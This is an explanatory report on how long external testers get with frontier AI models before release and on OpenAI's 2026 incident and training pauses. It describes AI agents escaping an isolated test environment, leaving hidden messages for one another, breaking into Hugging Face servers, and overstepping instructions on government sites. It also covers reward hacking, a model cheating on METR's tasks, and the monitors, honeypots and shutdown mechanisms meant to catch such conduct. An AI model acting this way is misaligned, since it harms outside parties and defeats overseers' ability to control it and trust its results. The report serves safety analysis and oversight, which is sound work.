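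For more than a year, nobody outside the department had a reliable total of the cancelled contracts. Democratic committee staff counted 655 through May 2025, while the VA had given Congress a list of about 445. Kasperowicz explained in *VA Shuffles Money from Canceled Contracts* (2025) that winding down a contract can take months. But Fahrenthold, Nehamas and Singer-Vine found in *Facing painful cuts, the VA reported dubious savings to DOGE* that the VA had also claimed credit for cancelling contracts it hadn't cancelled.

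The VA had ended 435 of the 2,210 contract actions examined, according to a count the inspector general published in September 2026 (Mordowanec, 2026, *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year*). A contract action can be a single order under a larger contract. The 435 were worth about $1.1 billion. The department had either reinstated the other 1,775 or never ended them. *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the department had first given a value of $120.9 billion, about 110 times as much.

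About four-fifths of the actions therefore survived, which is good evidence that somebody rejected or reversed proposed cuts. The senators had asked for a review going back to 20 January 2025, two months before the tool, so the figures don't measure its accuracy. They also don't show whether the VA ended the right 435.

VA officials maintain that the cancellations had "no negative impact". But Benjamin Ambrose, who worked under a cancelled contract, told lawmakers in June 2025 that nobody was left at the department to do his work. His job had been to correct errors between VA computer systems that prevented veterans from receiving benefits.

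## How much time safety testers get, 2023–2026

The VA could have compared its contract tool's answers with those of its own staff, but testers of a new general-purpose AI model have no such answers to use. They have to find out whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon, break into computer networks or mislead its developers, and they often have to invent the tests first.

Developers do much of the safety testing themselves, but they also give early access to outside organisations, known as external evaluators. METR and Apollo Research, which both tested GPT-4o, are among the best known, as is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The developer decides when evaluators receive a model and how long they have before its release.

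### From six months to a few days

OpenAI allowed six months for testing GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, but gave some testers of its o3 model only days in the spring of 2025. The figures come from the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025). The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, according to the summary *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). They said testing had become shorter and less thorough. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that some testers had less than a week, and quotes one as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". The sources blamed OpenAI's wish to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

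The drop was probably less steep than those two figures suggest. The six months seem to cover all of GPT-4's testing, while the few days were what some individual testers had. METR tested o3 and the smaller o4-mini for three weeks. OpenAI reported 15 days, which matches METR's figure if the company counted only working days.

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the periods that developers and evaluators have published. An AI model did most of the research and miclchen checked only some of it, but the developers' and evaluators' own documents confirm several of the entries.

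| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| OpenAI o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
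| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

METR had more time with OpenAI's models in 2025 than in 2024, so the table doesn't show a steady decline. In 2024, OpenAI also squeezed its own tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic dangers into about a week. The table covers only cases with published figures.

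The length of access also differs between companies. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI said the longest continuous access it had given an external evaluator was two to three weeks. Google DeepMind reported three to five weeks, and xAI more than five. However, xAI didn't name its evaluators, so outsiders can't judge how they used the time.

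In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers said they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. The testers did not name themselves or the models. Together with the three days given to test Claude Opus 4.6, this is reasonable evidence that very short tests still happen at leading companies, but it can't show how common they are.

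### What a short test leaves out

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that evaluators given one to three weeks can often identify only obvious weaknesses. They can try standard prompts and public tests, but they usually lack the time to design new methods, adapt old ones or rerun failed tests.

Safety testers need new tests as models become too capable for the old ones. Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, given 30 attempts at each, and Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that its existing cybersecurity tests could no longer track progress. Harder tests can also be expensive to build. The head of the testing company EquiStamp told Axios that a new cybersecurity test he had been asked for would require unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000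 to $100,000 each.

Evaluators then have to draw out the model's full ability, which they call elicitation. A model usually works inside a scaffold, software that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps, and a poor scaffold can hide its ability. In one of Anthropic's automated tests, Opus 4.6 scored more than twice as high with an experimental scaffold as with the standard one. A team with time for only the standard scaffold would have recorded less than half the score the model could reach.

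METR has repeatedly warned that its limited tests may understate a model's capabilities. After six days with o1-preview in 2024, METR reported that the model did no better than the best existing public models, but that it "could not confidently upper-bound" the model's capabilities. A little work on the scaffold had already raised the scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR wrote that it had used only simple scaffolds in its longer test of o3 and expected more effort to produce higher scores.

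Testers also have to read the transcripts, the records of what the model did in each attempt, because a score can be misleading, as METR (2026) found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the attempts in which it cheated.

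| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | About 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It concluded from other test results and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. It didn't blame a lack of time, and an extra week with the same tasks might not have helped much. But a team that didn't check how the model got its scores could have overestimated the time horizon more than twentyfold.

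The effect of testing time is easiest to quantify for repeated trials. External evaluators often share a rate-limited connection to the model. If the limit allows 100 long trials a day, they can run 300 in three working days and 2,000 in 20. If no trial shows a dangerous behaviour, the rule of three would put its rate below 1% after the three-day test and below 0.15% after the 20-day test. A model that misbehaves once in 1,000 trials would have a 74% chance of passing the three-day test and a 14% chance of passing the 20-day test.

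Developers have only the time between the testers' results and the planned launch for repairs and retests. METR received GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. If METR had found a serious danger, OpenAI would have had to repair the model and have it retested within six days or delay the launch.

### OpenAI's case for automation

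OpenAI responded to the Financial Times report by saying that automated testing had made its work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

Automation can save time. Anthropic used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to screen 1,000 transcripts of Opus 4.6 for signs that the new model was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities. Researchers reviewed only the cases Sonnet flagged. At five minutes per transcript, a person would have needed about 83 hours to read them all. Anthropic found no explicit case, but warned that subtle underperformance could easily escape a check like this.

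How much time automation saves depends on which steps it speeds up. Suppose an evaluation takes 20 working days: six for building tasks, five for running them, five for reading transcripts, and four for fixing faulty tests and repeating them. If automation makes the runs ten times faster, the total falls only to 15.5 days. To finish in five days, the company would also have to automate most of the building, reading and fixing, where mistakes are harder to notice. AI models can do much more of that work now than when Heidecke gave his answer in 2025, but their judgement then needs checking too.

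OpenAI had also promised to check how dangerous its models could become after further training on specialised material, for example in biology. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that the company had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI answered that there was no standard requirement for such tests, and that it followed best practice and described its methods openly. Even if that is so, running the other tests faster doesn't show what the omitted one would have found.

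OpenAI could support its claim by running the automated tests on GPT-4 and comparing the results with what people found in six months. If the tests found the same dangers within a week, that would be much better evidence than a general statement about efficiency.

Another argument for shorter tests is that companies now release models more often, and each may differ less from the last, so some of the earlier evidence still applies. In his post *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the gap between releases at a month or two, even for Anthropic. With six weeks between releases, a four-week test of every model would take up two-thirds of the interval. Charnock and colleagues accept lighter access for minor updates and models that pose little risk. But somebody has to establish that an update is minor, and Mowshowitz himself thinks a few days are not enough for outside testers.

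### Testing an earlier checkpoint

Evaluators often test a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, because the final version doesn't exist yet. The Decoder reported that a former OpenAI employee told the Financial Times that relying on such tests was bad practice. OpenAI said its checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models.

Anthropic's experience with Opus 4.6 partly supports both sides. Some checkpoints did better on tests involving biological and other weapons, and others did better on hacking or independent work. Anthropic therefore assessed the danger using the highest score any checkpoint had achieved. This rule is cautious because an ability that seems to disappear late in training may still be there.

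Anthropic also looked for tasks on which a later checkpoint did clearly worse than an earlier one, and found eight among about 200. In three of them, scores fell because the later versions refused more often to answer questions about dangerous substances. Most results therefore carried over to later checkpoints in this respect, but the comparison covered only falling scores, and an evaluator with an early checkpoint would worry more about rising ones.

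A model's behaviour, as well as its ability, can change late in training. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or Chinese. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users, was a more serious example because the fault appeared only when the company combined several changes. An evaluator who tested the model before that last step would have approved a version that users never received.

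Giving evaluators more time can widen the gap between the model they test and the one that is released. If the launch date is fixed, a developer has to hand over the model four weeks before launch to give evaluators four weeks, and it may keep training the model in the meantime. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the released version may then differ too much from the one tested. One remedy is to do the slow work on an early checkpoint and repeat the most important tests on the final one. OpenAI gave external evaluators both early checkpoints and final candidates for GPT-5, and METR had the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol.

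### Three days with Claude Opus 4.6

The UK AI Security Institute used its three working days to test whether an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 would sabotage safety research. The test places the model in a simulated AI company as a research assistant. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) describes the same kind of test on earlier models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator who already has such a test can do far more in three days than one who has to build it.

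The institute found no sabotage, and found that Opus 4.6 refused 26% of safety research tasks, compared with 62% for Sonnet 4.5 and 60% for Opus 4.5. It later confirmed that its conclusions seemed to hold for the released model. In a statement that Anthropic printed in full, the institute warned that the model might still commit sabotage, but only extremely rarely or when confident that nobody would catch it. The institute had tested a limited number of scenarios and did not test for other dangers.

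Apollo Research received checkpoints on 24 and 26 January, less than two weeks before the launch on 5 February. It saw no extreme misbehaviour in its first tests, but the model's outputs often mentioned that it was being tested. Apollo decided that it would learn little without substantial new experiments, which would take significant time, so it gave no formal assessment. Apollo and Anthropic wrote in their summary that Apollo's work should not count as evidence for or against the model's safety.

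Apollo's decision is probably the clearest documented case of an evaluation that needed more time than the release schedule allowed. It also shows that an evaluator can refuse to give general approval based on a few days of reassuring results. Anthropic released the model anyway, relying mainly on its own much larger set of tests.

Evaluators depend on developers for information as well as time. METR based its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly on OpenAI's assertions about how it had trained the model and what it expected the model to do. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* says METR takes no payment for such work. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says this review was meant to protect confidential information and didn't change its conclusions. It also says the public shouldn't treat the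 evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, made a similar point to Axios. He said companies give access voluntarily and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side", which he thought explained both the short tests and the limited access. An evaluator who publicly demands another month of testing may get no access to the next model.

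### Debugging the tests with the tested model

Anthropic disclosed in the Opus 4.6 system card, under the heading "On evaluation integrity under time pressure", that its staff had used the model extensively to debug the software used to evaluate it, analyse results and fix problems. Anthropic acknowledged that a model with harmful aims could use such work to influence the tests meant to detect those aims.

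Anthropic didn't think this had been a significant risk with Opus 4.6, because it had found no evidence that the model had coherent, dangerous aims. That reasoning is partly circular, since the model had helped debug some of the tests behind it, but the UK AI Security Institute had also run its own test and Anthropic's researchers had examined the model's internal workings. In any case, an ordinary mistake is more likely than sabotage. For example, the model could "fix" a failing test by making it easier, which would change the score, possibly without anyone noticing.

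Anthropic also warned that, while schedules stay this tight, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. Few developers have been so open about rushing. The statement is good evidence that time pressure changed how Anthropic ran its evaluations, though the company didn't identify any wrong results in it.

The same system card shows another sign of strain. Anthropic tested whether the model could plan to misbehave so rarely that testers would miss it, but found that it had failed to bring out the model's full ability, badly enough to undermine its confidence in the results. It had no other test of this ability ready.

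Some people who work in AI safety worry that their field is becoming careless. The essay *Quality Matters Most When Stakes are Highest*, by one of them, argues that people who believe they have little time left will be tempted to lower their standards because so much depends on their work. Its examples include accepting Claude's code without reading it carefully, and ignoring a failed evaluation with suspicious results because the release date is close and such tests often break anyway.

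The essay compares this with the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-suk, whose 2004 claim to have cloned a human embryo may have begun as an honest mistake. A year later, with patients and the whole country expecting a cure, he published invented data. Several readers objected that Hwang's case involved dishonesty, not haste. One argued that because computing power and attention are scarce, rough work on many safety measures could be better than perfect work on a few, if researchers admit the flaws. Another pointed out that ten quick papers offer ten chances of a useful result, and that somebody can later repeat the best one carefully.

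Those replies are persuasive for exploratory research, where a wrong result mostly wastes time. They are weaker for a test that decides whether a company releases a model, because the release goes ahead before anyone repeats the test. The essay raises a concern and gives some examples, but it doesn't measure how often standards slip. One reader suggested that organisations could find out by paying perhaps $25,000 to anyone who discovers an error that changes a study's main result.

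### Rules on testing time

The European Union comes closest to specifying a period. Its AI Act regulates general-purpose models, and the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes one way for developers to comply. Companies that sign the code must give evaluation teams enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods.

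Twenty business days, or four weeks, is nearly seven times as long as the UK AI Security Institute had with Opus 4.6. Charnock and colleagues call the period a requirement in one passage, but the code gives it as an example. The twenty days also include time for designing the tests, which an evaluator may finish before receiving the model, so a shorter period of access doesn't automatically violate the code.

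Signatories must also bring in independent external evaluators unless their model is similar to one already judged acceptably safe, or they search early and find nobody qualified. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) calls the code "a voluntary tool", and developers can show in other ways that they meet the law. The law has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to demand information, obtain access to models or order a recall were due to begin a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

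In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Thirty days is about as long as the EU's 20 business days, but it is a maximum, so a company that gave the government two days would still be within the framework.

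According to Callahan's *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway*, the government cleared GPT-5.6 under the framework on 26 June, and the model became generally available on 9 July. Between those dates, only users approved by the White House had access, according to thezvi's *GPT-5.6*. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, which makes it hard for outsiders to learn how long government testers have had with any model.

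### Whether a test before release comes too late

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, thinks the debate about these last few weeks focuses on the wrong moment. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote in a post quoted by Axios. He argued that a capable model with harmful aims could do damage earlier, during training or while the company is testing it. He and some other evaluators want outside testing to happen during training.

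METR also wrote, in its report on GPT-5, that developers should ideally make such assessments before or during training. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it was already using GPT-5 widely internally by the time external evaluators finished testing it. Even a perfect test before release could therefore have protected only the public.

Hobbhahn's objection applies less to misuse. Someone who wants a model's help with a biological weapon usually can't get it until the company releases the model, so a test just before release can still prevent that harm. Earlier testing would also ease some of the time pressure before launch, because evaluators could build their tasks and scaffolds months ahead. They would still need to test the final version, but they would have less left to do.

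The week before Axios published its article, OpenAI's models, acting on their own, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test.

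## OpenAI's security incident and training pauses, 2026

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of their hacking ability began escaping their isolated environment, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do this. An OpenAI team had noticed unauthorised activity in late May, but the company didn't connect its models with the break-in until 20 July.

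OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, and in September it paused again. Most of the evidence comes from the company's own documents. In them, OpenAI gives precise dates and admits mistakes, but it doesn't blame a deadline or a rival.

The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran it without some of the protections that customers' versions have, because it wanted to know how dangerous its models could be before deciding what safeguards they needed. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had just become generally available, also took part. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

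### What OpenAI knew, and when

OpenAI has not published what it would have lost by stopping at each point, so the last column of this table is inferred from what was running at the time.

| Date | What people knew | Who knew | Decision | Likely cost of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | An internal team | Work continued | Delay to research models |
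| 27 June | Agents in a hacking test were moving through the internal network | On-call staff | No need to stop the run | One test run, which OpenAI could repeat |
| 5–7 July | Agents' activity had led to an outage, and an internal service had been compromised | Incident responders and their leaders | Repair the service and resume testing | Later test results |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had suffered a break-in | OpenAI, as a customer | Ask whether OpenAI's data was affected | Interrupted tests |
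| 19–20 July | OpenAI's own agents were probably responsible | Security staff, then executives | Stop and block the test | Weeks of delayed research |

An agent here is a copy of a model that uses software tools to work through a task. OpenAI meant most agents to work alone, but in May some began leaving messages for one another on an internal service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team saw an agent doing this in late May, and also saw agents on the internet without permission. It doesn't name the team or say whom the team told.

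Stopping training then would probably have done the most good. During May and June, OpenAI was training several research models, including the one that later led the break-in. Part of that model's training took place while the unauthorised messages and internet access were available. A halt would have delayed a model with no launch date. But the team might have had to work out which of many training runs were affected, and it had not yet seen harm to anyone outside the company.

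The 27 June alert gave OpenAI more evidence. Responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts this among several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

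The staff may have found the alert less alarming because it came from a test in which models are supposed to attack software. If so, the decision resembles the normalisation of deviance at NASA, where engineers came to accept a warning sign because no visible harm had followed earlier ones. But OpenAI hasn't published the staff's reasons.

Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the internal service and it stopped working. The next day, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it and closed the known way in. On-call staff had identified the message board eight days earlier, but the leaders of the response didn't know about it or understand the significance of the agents' communication, so OpenAI repaired the security flaw without asking why its models kept looking for one.

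A pause would probably have been least disruptive at this point, because the outage had already interrupted the work. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and within about a day agents had reached the internet again by another route. The company says it had tested the isolated environment before the incident. Neither of its accounts describes the retest that was needed, an attempt to break out of the repaired environment before the evaluations resumed.

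OpenAI's log records three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service on 6 July, all of which failed. Three failures would be weak evidence of safety even for an ordinary fault. They are even weaker evidence here, because the usual calculation depends on every trial being alike, and an agent that fails can try something different next time.

The break-in began on 11 July, 14 days after the on-call staff's decision and four days after the evaluations resumed. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day to ask about its own data. On 19 July, a separate alert led OpenAI to discover that agents had gained control of part of its infrastructure. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on 20 July, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack.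 OpenAI disclosed its involvement a day later.

OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of research models. It then found another version still running and shut that down on 29 July.

### Whether haste played a part

OpenAI blames part of the failure on how it handled early warnings. It promised clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. A company without such rules could make the same mistakes even with no deadline. No customer was waiting for the main research model, which also counts against haste as the cause.

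Timing is the best evidence on the other side. The US government cleared GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day before the alert. OpenAI resumed its evaluations two days after discovering a serious compromise, and put the model on general release two days later, on 9 July. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models in those evaluations, so a long halt could have been awkward, but nothing OpenAI has published links the release to either decision.

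Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference in August that the company had begun "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. This suggests that research had been moving too fast for security to keep up, though Dalton was describing the company's general pace, not the choices its staff made in June and July.

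OpenAI was under commercial pressure that summer too. The Chinese business journalist 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, relayed reports that investors were disappointed with its growth. Its revenue had risen 18% to $6.7 billion in the second quarter, while Anthropic's exceeded $11.5 billion. OpenAI's operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Such results might lead a company to hurry, but they aren't evidence that OpenAI did so on any particular day.

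OpenAI already had automated systems that examined its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes while working on a task. These systems covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the evaluations in this incident. OpenAI had focused them on the work it considered riskiest, and it misjudged which work that was.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because the company had improved its detection of this kind of behaviour with hindsight. Still, it suggests that OpenAI could have caught the problem without months of extra testing.

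On this evidence, poor communication and a misjudged risk explain the incident better than haste does. A short stop in June would still probably have been worth the money. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported expert estimates that OpenAI spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate the break-in. If stopping the run on 27 June had cost $1 million, it would have been worthwhile with at least a 25% chance of preventing the incident at the lower estimate, or a 7% chance at the higher one. Including Hugging Face's costs and the cost of the later pauses would strengthen the case for stopping.

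### How training rewarded similar behaviour

Reinforcement learning makes whatever behaviour earns a high score more likely, including any parts the developers didn't want. Finding an unintended way to score well is called reward hacking.

OpenAI's investigators found examples when they reviewed the training records. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs, but it obtained the copy itself and pasted its code into the answer, and the scoring process rewarded it. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, although the website offered no way to set one. It took control of the computer to make the change and was also rewarded.

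Faulty tasks encouraged this behaviour. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on online documents the agent couldn't open. The agent kept working on it and tried to get around the restrictions. OpenAI repairs such tasks when it finds them, but says the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every task has a legitimate solution.

Training can spread a rare fault, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in one of every 1,000 attempts. The shortcut always succeeds, while honest work succeeds half the time. If each round of training reproduces behaviour in proportion to the reward it earns, the odds of taking the shortcut double every round.

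| Rounds of training | Attempts that use the shortcut |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 15 | 97% |

Real training is less regular, and developers remove many shortcuts as they find them. But the example shows why delay matters more here than with an ordinary software bug, which normally stays the same size until someone fixes it. If the developer catches this fault at round 5, about 97% of the model's attempts are still honest, compared with only half at round 10.

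OpenAI saw increases of this kind in training runs that contributed to the main research model. Attempts to probe forbidden parts of the computing environment became more common. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI says rewards reinforced the behaviour and may have contributed to what the model did in July. It doesn't claim to have proved this, which would require repeating the training without those rewards and comparing the results.

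ExploitGym then exposed the model to the conditions that brought out the behaviour. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its public products allow, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to join the message board.

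Much of the cheating could not have raised the agents' scores. Many agents had found the expected answer days earlier but continued attacking Hugging Face on the assumption that the scoring process would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this.

Some agents refused to join in. One described what the others were doing as "clearly unethical" and left. Training had not removed every restraint, but the agents that followed their instructions couldn't protect Hugging Face from the others. OpenAI is now training its models to report when a task is broken, and to ask for help or stop instead of looking for a way around the rules.

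### What the first pause bought

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August, after the pause had ended. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Smaller training runs then restarted, but the largest planned run stayed on hold. According to Forlini, OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over a safety concern.

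The break-in was only one reason for the pauses. In early August, OpenAI tested Astra, its next major model, and found that it might be exceptionally good at hacking. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level in its Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had adequate safeguards.

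Staff used the time to strengthen the isolated environments, cut off more routes to the internet, and attack their own defences to look for weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming. OpenAI moved safety research to the new environments first, which reduced the delay that a pause can cause to that work.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the monitoring flagging worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In July, agents took less than 13 hours to get from running code on one Hugging Face server to administrator access across several groups of servers. An hour's delay would have been a small part of that time, if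 the monitoring had detected the activity.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute it covers, meaning the computing used to run a model rather than train it. On the same hardware, work that used to take ten days would take twelve. The increase varies widely between tasks and doesn't apply to OpenAI's total computing.

OpenAI said the pause brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not give an amount. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company still expected to release new models soon but that the slowdown would affect later ones, according to 刘. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted the largest training run on 28 August, once its new requirements were in place. It still held back some smaller experiments.

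By then, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the critical threshold. It had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks, and on 1 September it announced that the safeguards were good enough to release the model soon. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI expected some of the new safeguards to interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work.

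### How much the Astra test proves

OpenAI built a new test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added a honeypot, a tempting target outside the assignment, to each one. Testers watched whether the model would attack the honeypot instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack it in 56% of the tests. Astra never did, and it still solved some tasks legitimately.

This is good evidence that the two models behave differently under those conditions. If Astra had the same 56% rate, the chance of seeing no attempted attacks in even ten tests would be about three in 10,000 (0.44¹⁰). But by the rule of three, the true rate could still be up to about 3% after 100 clean tests, or 0.3% after 1,000. At 0.3%, a million runs during training would include about 3,000 attempted attacks.

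OpenAI ran the comparison in a simulated environment without the safeguards that customers' versions have, so the 56% doesn't describe GPT-5.6 Sol in normal use. In a related experiment, OpenAI found that its standard instructions and software for ChatGPT could reduce the frequency of attempts to compromise its infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The company had these protections in July but left them out of the evaluation to measure the models' full ability.

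The internal research model, not GPT-5.6 Sol, led the break-in, but the published comparison includes neither that model nor a version of Astra from before the pause. Some of the training methods behind Astra's result were in development before the incident, so the test can't show how much of the improvement came from the extra weeks.

The test also closely resembles the incident it came from, and OpenAI had emphasized staying within permissions when it trained Astra. The company warns that future incidents may be different. Researchers had a similar problem when they tested their COVID-19 models on images from familiar hospitals. A stronger test would use temptations that Astra's developers hadn't had in mind during training, preferably chosen by someone outside OpenAI.

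The published result can't rule out that evaluation awareness also had an effect. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real work, and a conspicuous target beside an impossible hacking task might reveal that the task is a test.

Two other tests agree with the honeypot results. In one, Astra never tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had just blocked an action. In the other, people tried to trick the models into helping with forbidden hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but it still leaves 8.5% of the requests for other safeguards to catch.

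### The second pause

On 20 September, just over three weeks after the largest training run restarted, another agent reached the live internet without permission. It was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the restrictions and used a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. It later halted all other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and done more red-teaming, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

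OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. The wider halt became public several days after the affected run stopped. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI decided on it hours after disclosing separate incidents from the summer, in which agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions. One agent found public information from the financial regulator and posted it elsewhere on the internet. The agencies said they had found no sign that the agents obtained non-public information.

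The September incident showed that the first pause had not fully fixed the problem. OpenAI had spent weeks isolating its models from the internet, and its staff and automated tools had tested the new defences by attacking them, but a model found a gap they had missed. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the mechanism for stopping the model had also failed.

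After the July outage, OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing within days. This time it stopped work that had shown no fault, checked the repair and looked for further gaps before restarting. Only the July incident involved a break-in at another company. The earlier stop in September may have helped prevent one, but the agent may never have attempted one.

OpenAI has since moved its most advanced training offline. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a system that automatically stops work if monitoring detects a model on the internet. Another mechanism can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. That is much shorter than the hour the August procedure allowed for an alert and a decision, but the 35 seconds start only after a person or an automatic check has decided to stop.

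### Safety cases before training

When OpenAI explained the second pause, it said its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to industries where failures can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already urged governments to encourage AI companies to produce safety cases.

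On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documents should be required before any advanced reinforcement learning run continues. Most such proposals instead concern the decision to release a system. The paper called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear power stations, and each new level of ability can bring unexpected behaviour.

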